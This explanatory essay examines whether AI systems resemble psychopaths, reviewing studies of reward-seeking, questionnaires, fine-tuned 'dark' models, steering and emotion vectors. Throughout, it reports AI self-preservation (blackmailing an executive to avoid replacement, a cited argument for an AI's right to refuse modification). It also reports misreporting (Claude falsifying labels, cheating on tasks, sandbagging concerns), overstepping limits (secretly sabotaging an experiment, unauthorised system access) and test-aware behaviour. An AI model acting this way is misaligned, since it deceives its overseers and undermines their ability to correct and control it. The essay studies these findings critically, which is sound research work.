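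A reward-seeker and an honest model behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

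The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The same thing happened with matters of no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that the honesty result held in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports. They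 also checked the method on models they had trained to please one particular party, and in short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

Most of the late version's honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader would reward. It nearly always kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. This behavior was opportunistic, but it showed no sign of the anger or the wish to dominate that make human psychopaths dangerous. These versions had also not gone through the safety training that released models receive. Højmark and colleagues warn, though, that such training might only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings.

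vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in whatever way produces the effect, so the result limits the original finding without refuting it.

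*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to explain why such a habit would spread. The equation relates how fast a trait spreads through a population to how closely it goes along with reproductive success. In training, the model's own attempts are the population and reward takes the place of offspring. In the paper's simple simulation, a trait that was not part of the reward function became more common when it happened to accompany good actions and rarer when it accompanied bad ones. If no attempt showed the trait, nothing changed. Lying could spread this way without being rewarded directly if successful attempts tend to contain lies, and honesty could spread the same way.

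Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure these pressures, tested on several models and training set-ups. Variety in training may be one such pressure, because a trick for passing one kind of test earns nothing on other tasks, while considering what the grader wants helps on all of them. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety let reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even when it started out very rare.

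These models bear on the dispute between Byrnes and the critics who trust in good character. Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of cheating. After seven rounds the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, and the model cheats in 56 per cent of attempts. If cheating had started a hundred times rarer, it would need about seven more rounds to get there. As long as cheating keeps its advantage, initial good character only delays the result, which is roughly Byrnes's point about dilution. But training ends at some point, and a behaviour the model never tries cannot spread. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* supports the critics, since in its simulations the strategies a model starts with can determine which one it ends up with.

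Developers can also take the advantage away by changing the reward function. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning gave some indication of its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change greatly. Predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured each behaviour, and changes to the reward function reduced misbehaviour about as much as predicted. This suggests that developers can reduce misbehaviour that graders can detect, but a better reward function cannot penalise misbehaviour they miss, such as the van seller's safest lies.

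### The psychopathy pill

Even if training did give an AI moral motivation, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to remove it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies and might even make them enjoy killing babies. Nobody who took it would suffer any consequences. She thinks decent people would refuse it, even for a reward. An AI that could rewrite its own weights would face a similar choice about whatever moral sense it had acquired from human writing and its developers, and many AI safety theorists would expect it to delete anything that got in its way.

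Whether an agent would delete its penalty for lying depends on what the penalty covers. In the van seller example, suppose the agent with the 12-point penalty considers deleting it. Without the penalty, it would tell the lies with a 0.1 chance of discovery and gain 5 points from each. But it has to decide while it still has the penalty. If the penalty applies to any lie the agent brings about, including those its altered self would tell, each one is worth −7 and the agent keeps the penalty. If the agent objects only to its own discomfort when it lies, deletion removes the discomfort, every lie is worth 5, and the agent deletes the penalty.

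People refuse the pill because they care about the babies. Someone who cared only about avoiding guilt would have good reason to take it, and people do drink to quiet their consciences. So feeling guilt doesn't guarantee that a moral sense will last, in a machine or a person.

Sekatskaya says that an AI would keep its moral sense if it were a free agent and its moral sense were part of its core identity. This fits the case of the agent that refuses. She adds that people would have to recognise AIs as agents with legal rights, including protection from changes they have not agreed to. She argues that developers who threaten to modify a model unless it adopts their values teach it to pretend. The o3 results give her some support, since the late version's honesty followed the grader.

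Her remedy has a serious drawback, because the same reasoning protects a bad moral sense as well as a good one. The first van seller has no penalty for lying. If its developers offered to add one, it would calculate that it would lose 5 points for every safe lie it gave up, and refuse. A right to refuse changes would let it go on lying.

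## Psychopathic traits and emotion in language models

If a model had something like the van seller's penalty for lying, it would be in the model's weights, put there by training rather than written by hand. To find out what training has produced, some researchers give models psychological questionnaires written for people. Others strengthen or weaken parts of a model's internal activity while it answers. Both approaches test the claims that models have no affect and that this would make them callous.

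### Psychopathy questionnaires

Researchers cannot score a model on Hare's checklist, which requires a file on the person's past, so they use questionnaires designed for ordinary adults. One of the most popular is the Short Dark Triad, a list of 27 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5. Nine statements measure psychopathy, nine measure narcissism and nine measure Machiavellianism (a tendency towards strategic manipulation).

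*Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (2022) compared several models with the average of 7,863 people from ten earlier studies. GPT-3 scored 0.84 points above the human average on psychopathy, a large difference on a five-point scale, while GPT-4 scored below it. GPT-4 also had some of the lowest scores in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), but most of the models in that comparison answered so inconsistently that their scores may not have measured a stable trait.

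In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) used a test written for language models. For each trait, the test describes about a thousand everyday situations. Each situation comes with four responses, two of which a person high in the trait would choose, and a model's score is the share of its answers that are one of those two. The researchers told seven models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Most scored close to zero on psychopathy, higher on narcissism and highest on Machiavellianism.

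Popa and colleagues then changed only the introduction. When they told the models they were applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre, all seven gave fewer psychopathic answers. When the job was a leadership post that involved harming employees, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism, but their psychopathy scores moved in different directions. Finally, they told the models to aim for "a ruthless strategic profile". Most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points, and several models' psychopathy scores also rose a lot.

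People fake their answers too, so a psychologist assessing a prisoner also reads the prisoner's records. With a model, it is unclear what the undistorted answer would be. The promise of privacy is also a prompt, and the model responds to it as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. If a chatbot is always playing some character, a questionnaire can only score that character. The default character's score may still be worth knowing, because most users meet that character, but only if the score predicts how the character acts.

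So far, questionnaire scores have predicted models' behaviour poorly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the statements, but much less stable when they reversed the order of the options. The researchers also had the models do everyday tasks, such as writing reference letters for male and female students or recommending neighbourhoods to black and white people moving to a new city. No questionnaire predicted how the models did these tasks, and on sexism and racism, the models with better scores tended to behave worse.

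*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap for personality traits. Small and medium-sized models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour about as often as chance would predict, and larger models' did so only occasionally. Jung and colleagues did find that scores on different questionnaires were related in the ways psychologists expect from people. Models have apparently learned which opinions go together, so a model that answers one questionnaire like a callous person will probably answer the next one that way too.

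### Training a model to answer like a psychopath

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, deliberately made callous models so that researchers could study how such traits arise. They started with seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. To make the psychopathic versions, they fine-tuned each model to give the highest-scoring answer to every item on a 64-item self-report psychopathy scale. OpenAI's usage policies excluded 20 of the items, so they trained its models on the other 44. They made Machiavellian versions with 36 items and narcissistic ones with 40. They also made "light" versions by training models on the opposite answers.

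These tiny amounts of training data changed the models' answers to questions that were not in the training set. On the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training scales, the average psychopathy score rose from 2.16 in the original models to 3.58 in the psychopathic versions. On an empathy questionnaire, the psychopathic versions claimed far more pleasure in other people's suffering, but about as much ability to read emotions as the original models. They endorsed harmful acts in 50 per cent of the dilemmas where the harm is wrong under nearly any moral theory, up from 22 per cent. When they could gain by lying to another player in a game, they lied in about half the trials, while the original models lied in about a third.

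This looks like the psychopath's profile, but the training was less specific than the labels suggest. The Machiavellian versions scored higher on psychopathy (3.86) than the psychopathic versions, and all the dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism. Fine-tuning seems to have produced a generally nasty character whichever scale the researchers used.

Lulla and colleagues also tested 318 people online and argue that the models closely mirrored them, but the match is imperfect. Among the people, low empathy, sex and age predicted psychopathy, and neither lying nor answers to the dilemmas improved the prediction. But the psychopathic models lied more and endorsed more harm. Every test of the models asked them to choose a number or one of two options, and Lulla and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned models had become worse at following instructions in general. Their experiment therefore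 shows that callous answers spread to other questions, but not what such a model would do when given a real task.

### Emergent misalignment

Other experiments have found that the effects of bad training spread far beyond questionnaires. Lulla and colleagues review research in which models fine-tuned on insecure code or on wrong answers to simple questions went on to produce harmful responses about unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment in 2025. In another experiment, models trained on incorrect answers to trivia questions began to produce hate speech and harmful stereotypes.

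The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's character. A language model can imitate many kinds of people, including those who would give a customer unsafe code without a warning. One easy way for fine-tuning to make such code more likely is to make the whole model more like those people, who would presumably also give bad advice about medicine or marriage. This fits work by Miles Wang and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning can activate internal features associated with a "bad persona".

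If the explanation is right, it is a problem for the artificial psychopath argument. A few dozen examples can make the same model more or less callous, and nobody supposes that they add or remove a feeling, so something other than feeling must make the difference. A defender of the argument can reply that a person's conscience is harder to change because feeling holds it in place. Emergent misalignment, in which a little narrow training can evidently do a lot of damage, gives this reply some force. It is also a problem for those of Byrnes's critics who hope that a model's good character will survive further training.

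### Steering a model towards exploitation

Unlike fine-tuning, which alters a model permanently, steering strengthens or weakens parts of a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks the model's activity into many features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text.

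To choose the features, Berg and Lulla had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items both as a ruthless manipulator and as a kind, honest person. They then picked the three features most distinctive of the manipulator, which were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they also prompted the unsteered model by telling it that it was deeply Machiavellian.

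| Average score (1 to 5) | Unsteered | Steered | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark choices in 12 situations | 1.38 | 2.15 | 4.83 |
| Short Dark Triad | 2.56 | 3.31 | 4.66 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.27 |

Berg and Lulla wrote the 12 situations themselves. The steered model became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work (both rose from 2 to 4 out of 5). It also became more willing to retaliate against someone who had insulted it in public.

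The headline result is an effect size of *d* = 10.62 for the 12 situations. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and in psychology a *d* of 0.8 usually counts as large. The value is so high here because the standard deviation is only about 0.07. The averages differ by 0.77 points, which need not mean a complete change of personality.

The standard deviation is small because each group consists of five runs of the same model on the same questions, not of different people. If someone weighs a suitcase five times on an accurate scale, then adds a book and weighs it five more times, *d* will be enormous even if the book is light, because the readings barely vary. The Machiavellian prompt produced a *d* of about 107 in the same way. The shift of 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is a better measure. The steered model's average of 2.15 was still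 well on the kind side of the midpoint.

Berg and Lulla say that cognitive empathy remained intact. It fell by 0.42 points, much less than callousness rose, but the runs varied so little that this fall still has a *d* of about 10. Measured by *d*, both this fall and the rise in exploitation look dramatic, but in points both changes were moderate. The empathy questionnaire asks respondents how well they read other people's emotions, so it recorded what the steered model claimed about its ability, not the ability itself.

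Their most surprising claim is that steering did not change deception. The evidence comes partly from a game in which the model knows what two options will pay and advises another player which one is better. Its answers never changed, even with the Machiavellian prompt. But when the researchers swapped the payoffs, the model still recommended option B. A model that recommends B regardless of the payoffs is not deciding whether to lie, so the game cannot show that steering left its honesty unchanged.

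The remaining evidence is two of the 12 situations, one about letting a colleague take the blame and one about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. The model gave the most honest answer to both, a score of 1, whether or not it was steered. Its answers could have changed, because the Machiavellian prompt raised the average for all 12 situations so high that none of them can have stayed at 1. The result is therefore real but rests on two questions. It also depends on what counts as deception. The steered model was more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited, which Berg and Lulla classed as exploitation, though the person who had misunderstood might consider it deception.

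They suggest that safety training has done more to stop models from lying than from taking advantage of people. That is plausible, but in the earlier experiment by Lulla and colleagues, the dark versions lied more in a similar game. Those figures are averages over seven models, and fine-tuning may change something that steering on three features does not.

Some of the other changes may come from disturbing the model rather than making it antisocial. Steering raised the share of dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm that nearly any moral theory would forbid from 20 to 48 per cent. But steering it in the opposite direction, which should have made it kinder, also raised the share, to 40 per cent. Berg and Lulla use "behaviour" to mean the model's ratings of imaginary conduct. In every test, the instructions told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and had to reply with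 a single digit.

Still, steering can show, as questionnaires alone cannot, that particular activity inside a model can cause callous answers, even in a model that usually answers kindly. Callousness in a model therefore looks like a pattern it learned from human writing and can express to different degrees, rather than the default state of anything that lacks feeling.

### The moral Turing test

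Eyal Aharoni, who led the forced-choice study of offenders, later gave GPT-4 a moral version of the Turing test. In the original test, a computer passes if people cannot distinguish its answers from a human's. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), he, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 philosophy undergraduates.

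At first the participants did not know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, and thought their writer was the better person. When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written half of the passages, 80 per cent of the participants identified its work more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the test, perhaps partly because it wrote too well. Its passages were also longer on average, and most participants mentioned length and word choice as clues.

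Aharoni and colleagues themselves compare GPT-4 to psychopaths, quoting the old phrase about knowing the words but not the music. GPT-4 could distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, but so can criminal psychopaths. Participants rated GPT-4 above the students on rationality and intelligence, but not on emotion or compassion.

The ratings do not support the analogy well. Participants rated GPT-4's passages as neither more nor less compassionate than the students', so if undergraduates are the standard for the music, GPT-4 matched it. The stronger part of the comparison is the warning that people will trust moral advice because it sounds good. Other models sound good too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) classified the moral reasoning of 13 models by Kohlberg's stages and found that nearly all of it belonged to the highest stages, which few people reach, although some models then chose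 actions that conflicted with their own reasons.

### Moral and conventional wrongs inside a model

In the moral Turing test, Aharoni and colleagues asked GPT-4 why an act was or was not wrong, but they did not ask, as Blair asked his offenders, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. A model might also answer that question correctly without much moral understanding, since its training data probably includes descriptions of Turiel's experiments. Levy objected to Blair's test because a clever respondent can report what other people think. This objection applies most strongly to a system trained to predict what people write.

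Some researchers have therefore looked for the distinction inside models. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe for each of six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty. A linear probe is a simple detector that reads a concept from a model's internal activity. The six patterns overlapped without merging into a single detector for anything moral, and matched non-moral concepts did not show the same overlap. Models therefore seem to represent moral concerns as related to one another, which a list of forbidden words would not require.

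This does not establish that they separate morality from etiquette. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) explains the difficulty. Researchers often call a component of a model moral because it responds differently to moral and neutral sentences, or because changing it changes a moral answer. But the component might handle rules of every kind, or might react only to a word such as "wrong". The study applies Turiel's contrast to 14 models. It tests whether the components that affect a moral answer matter more for moral questions than for questions of the same form about other norms, and whether this depends on the prompt containing a moral word.

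A model that used the same components for theft and for table manners would resemble Blair's ten psychopaths in one way, since they gave the same answers about moral and conventional wrongs. The model might still give different answers about the two, because shared components can produce different outputs. A model that used separate components might not be moved by either kind of wrong. These experiments concern moral knowledge, but the argument's more important claim is that nothing in the model could play the role of emotion.

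### Functional emotions

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that psychopaths have blunted affective machinery, while a language model has none. If "affective machinery" means internal states that influence behaviour as emotions do, there is now good evidence that language models have some.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and averaged it for each emotion. They then subtracted the activity that all the emotions had in common, and called the remaining pattern for each emotion an emotion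 vector.

The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user says they have taken Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose in the message towards a dangerous level makes the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "angry" vector was active when a user wanted help getting young, poorer customers to spend more.

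Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They offered it every pairing of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank low. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this would raise the activity's chance of being chosen over an equally ranked one from 50 to about 77 per cent. Adding "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points.

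The vectors also affected behaviour relevant to psychopathy, including blackmail and cheating. In one test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of such scenarios, though Anthropic says that the released model rarely does. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had similar effects on how often the model cheated on impossible programming tasks.

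Weakening the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, which is similar to the finding that psychopaths sweat less before an electric shock. But strengthening the "calm" vector reduced blackmail, even though psychopaths in films are usually calm. Moderate anger increased blackmail, while strong anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage. When the model blackmailed most, it was more like a cornered person than a cold one. On this evidence, engineers might make a model safer by reducing some of its functional emotions and strengthening others, which we would not expect from the comparison with psychopaths.

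At least one moral emotion, guilt, has a vector, which makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. The results Anthropic highlights on blackmail and cheating, however, concern desperation, calm, anger and nervousness. To test the artificial psychopath idea directly, researchers would need to weaken the vectors for guilt and compassion and measure whether the model treats people worse.

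The model's emotional language was a poor guide to its internal state. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more and filled its reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Cleckley's patients also sounded composed, so the comparison does hold in that a calm manner is unreliable in both cases. Anthropic worries that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to hide such states without removing them.

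*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions. People use emotional words to describe situations, so stories about desperate characters are also stories about characters who have run out of options. The "desperate" vector might therefore represent the situation rather than an emotional response to it. Steering with the vector would change behaviour in either case. If it represents the situation, a model that blackmails the executive acts on something like "there is no other way out", and developers might do better to change how the model assesses its options than to try to calm it down.

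The objection is fair, because Sofroniew and colleagues chose the emotion words in advance and the model wrote stories to match. But the two readings may not be sharply distinct. Fear in people is partly an assessment that something is dangerous, and a state that registers danger and pushes behaviour towards caution does much of what fear does. Either reading weakens the claim that nothing in the model steers conduct as emotions do.

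### Behaviour and feeling

None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress. They note that similar methods could extract patterns for many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness, and few people would infer from a hunger vector that a model was hungry. A system that predicts human writing has to represent hunger and grief, whether or not it feels them. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and again when it planned its own blackmail. The model can therefore use the same pattern for a character in an email and for the assistant, much as a novelist can imagine the despair of several characters.

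The vectors also differ from human moods, which can persist from one day to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's emotional state. Instead, the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is currently processing, and the model can use earlier words to reconstruct the emotional context. This difference does not settle whether the model feels, because nobody knows whether feeling requires a persistent state, but it makes comparisons with human emotion less secure.

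Experiments that change a model's internal state and measure the result can show what the state does, but no experiment of this kind can show whether the model feels it. If "affect" means felt emotion, the evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the premise that AI has no affect. But the argument also needs the premise that moral motivation depends on affect, and "affect" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If moral motivation depends on what emotions do, a model may have a working substitute. If it depends on how emotions feel, a defender of the argument has to explain why an unfelt state that already changes what a model prefers, and how often it resorts to blackmail, could never motivate it to keep a promise.

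## When models state a moral rule and then break it

According to the artificial psychopath argument, a machine will condemn an act and then commit it. Several research teams have looked for this behavior by giving a model a goal it can reach only by breaking a rule it normally upholds.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model that can take actions, such as sending emails, acts against the people it works for. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario, which researchers later used to test Claude's "desperate" vector. The researchers left the model, acting as an email assistant, only two real options: accept being replaced or threaten to reveal an executive's affair.

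Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. The researchers also noted that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real office would usually offer other options. Explicit instructions not to behave this way made the behaviour less common but did not stop it.

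Some models discussed the ethics of blackmail before going ahead with it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that was instructed to serve American interests. The model wrote that using the affair as leverage was "an ethical gray area" and "could be considered blackmail". It then added that being shut down would end its ability to serve those interests, and that the stakes were high.

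This is close to what the argument predicts, but the model did not plainly state that blackmail was wrong. It counted the wrong as a reason against blackmail but gave its goal more weight, like a van seller who lies because the penalty is too small. The written reasoning also may not show what drove the choice, since models sometimes leave out the real cause.

### Teaching a model to give better advice

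Newer models do far better on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail, and heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes Anthropic as saying that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers reran two of the 2025 scenarios on models from several companies, and none of the 48 attempts ended in the harmful act. But 48 attempts are few, and the scenarios had been public for a year, so the researchers called for harder and less public ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has improved models or only taught them to game the benchmarks.

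How Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude is more informative than the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down temptations very similar to those in the tests, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

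Then the researchers tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. These worked as well as the best of the earlier examples, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants Claude to have. A model trained on answers that skipped this step still misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs.

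The researchers changed how the model talked about other people's moral problems, and its own conduct changed too. This is evidence that moral talk and moral conduct are connected in language models. In a related experiment, models whose answers to open questions fitted the constitution better also blackmailed less often. Those models had received different amounts and kinds of training on the constitution, so the correlation doesn't show that someone could predict any model's conduct by interviewing it. All these results come from one company's tests of its own models, but they are the best evidence against the claim that a machine's moral talk is no guide to what it will do.

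### Playing a part, spotting a test and following orders

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail because nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation they fell back on what they had learned from predicting text. On this account, the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

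If this explanation is right, the comparison with psychopaths is misleading. A psychopath hides a single character, whereas the model has learned many, and the situation helps determine which one it plays. The threat can still harm the person who receives it, but the explanation suggests a different remedy, which is to make the model play the decent character in more situations.

Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on invented scenarios very like the tests, and it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Its perfect score was therefore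 partly a result of recognising that it was being tested, as the answers of Blair's offenders may have been. But 7 per cent is far below the rates of 2025, so recognising the test probably explains only part of the improvement, unless the suppression was very incomplete.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress that the cause was the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Believing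 they were in a simulation gives the models a good excuse only until they noticed signs that the systems were real, so the important question is what they did then.

Conflicting instructions are the third possible explanation. The quoted model cited its orders as its reason for blackmail, while psychopaths usually act for their own benefit. Obedience isn't much of a defence, since many obedient people have done terrible things, but it is a different fault from having no conscience. The conflict alone doesn't explain the behaviour, though. After the training on giving advice, a model with the same instructions considered blackmail, rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and concluded that the company had a right to shut it down.

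### Breaking one moral rule for another

Lynch and colleagues tested 14 newer models in simulated jobs, with another AI playing the users. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per model. They were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, so their figures show that such failures can happen, not how often they happen in ordinary use. They also warn against ranking the models by these results.

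In one scenario, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and asks an AI agent to help tidy the records before investors see them. DeepSeek V4 altered the records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

Lynch and colleagues found that models generally helped with wrongdoing such as concealing fraud when they failed to detect the harm. In the transcript they examine most closely, GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was concealing a fraud, although it had seen the payment and a lawyer's warning. In other runs, it noticed the fraud and refused to help. This pattern fits Newman's account of psychopathy as a failure to notice better than Blair's account of it as a failure to feel.

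Sometimes GPT-5.5 went to the other extreme and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro also acted on a moral objection. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly interfered with an experiment that it thought would take away another model's ability to refuse further training. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, but many openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission.

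The clearest case of dishonesty in a good cause involved Claude. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work would help a government watch its citizens, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that the label "compliant" would have that effect, it gave the wrong label 3 per cent of the time. When Opus 4.8 was allowed to decline to answer, it usually did, but it still gave the wrong label 17 per cent of the time.

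Models from other companies gave the false label much less often, but the researchers had chosen refusals that involved issues Claude models tend to care about. A psychopath would not lie to protect someone else's right to refuse, so Claude's fault here is closer to a zealot's. It needs a different remedy, because strengthening the model's concern for others could make it worse. But Claude still deceived the people it works for, which its constitution rules out, so the result is much the same for anyone relying on its honesty.

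### Stated values and chosen actions

Blackmail scenarios test one dramatic choice at a time. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) examined whether models' stated values match their choices across thousands of everyday situations. They used 56 values, such as honesty, equality and social power, in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic such as health or religion. They asked each model whether it agreed with a value, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

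F1 scores for the match between the models' stated values and their choices ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. An F1 score can be low even when most answers match, if one answer is much rarer than the other. For example, GPT-4o mini's choice contradicted its stated value in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15 per cent.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used a more natural test. They gave four models requests for advice, asked which of ten values the advice should encourage, and then had the models write the advice. Another model judged which values the advice supported. On a similar score, the match between the stated values and the advice was between 0.40 and 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random answers. Part of the mismatch is probably measurement error, since the judging model's agreement with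 human readers was good but far from perfect.

Asking the models to reason first lowered the match between their stated values and their advice in three of the four, though only by about 0.04. Models can therefore write out careful moral reasoning and still give advice that doesn't follow from it, which gives the argument some support. Rakshit and colleagues also looked at which values GPT-4o raised in its reasoning and then left out of its advice. It often dropped power, achievement and excitement, and more often kept security and concern for everyone's welfare, which is the reverse of what we would expect from a psychopath. However, although GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence, its advice matched its stated view of that value little better than chance.

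People also act against the values they state. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90 per cent of those that replied said no. Shen and colleagues took the term "value-action gap" from research on people, but they and Rakshit's team scored only models. Their results show that the gap is a matter of degree, but can't show whether models are less consistent than people. Some gap is normal in people with ordinary feelings.

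The studies also differ in what they count as an action. LaPiere's hotels had to accept or refuse real guests, while the models picked from a list or wrote advice about someone else's life. The experiments with AI agents come closer to testing conduct, because the model does the work itself.

### Cheating in company

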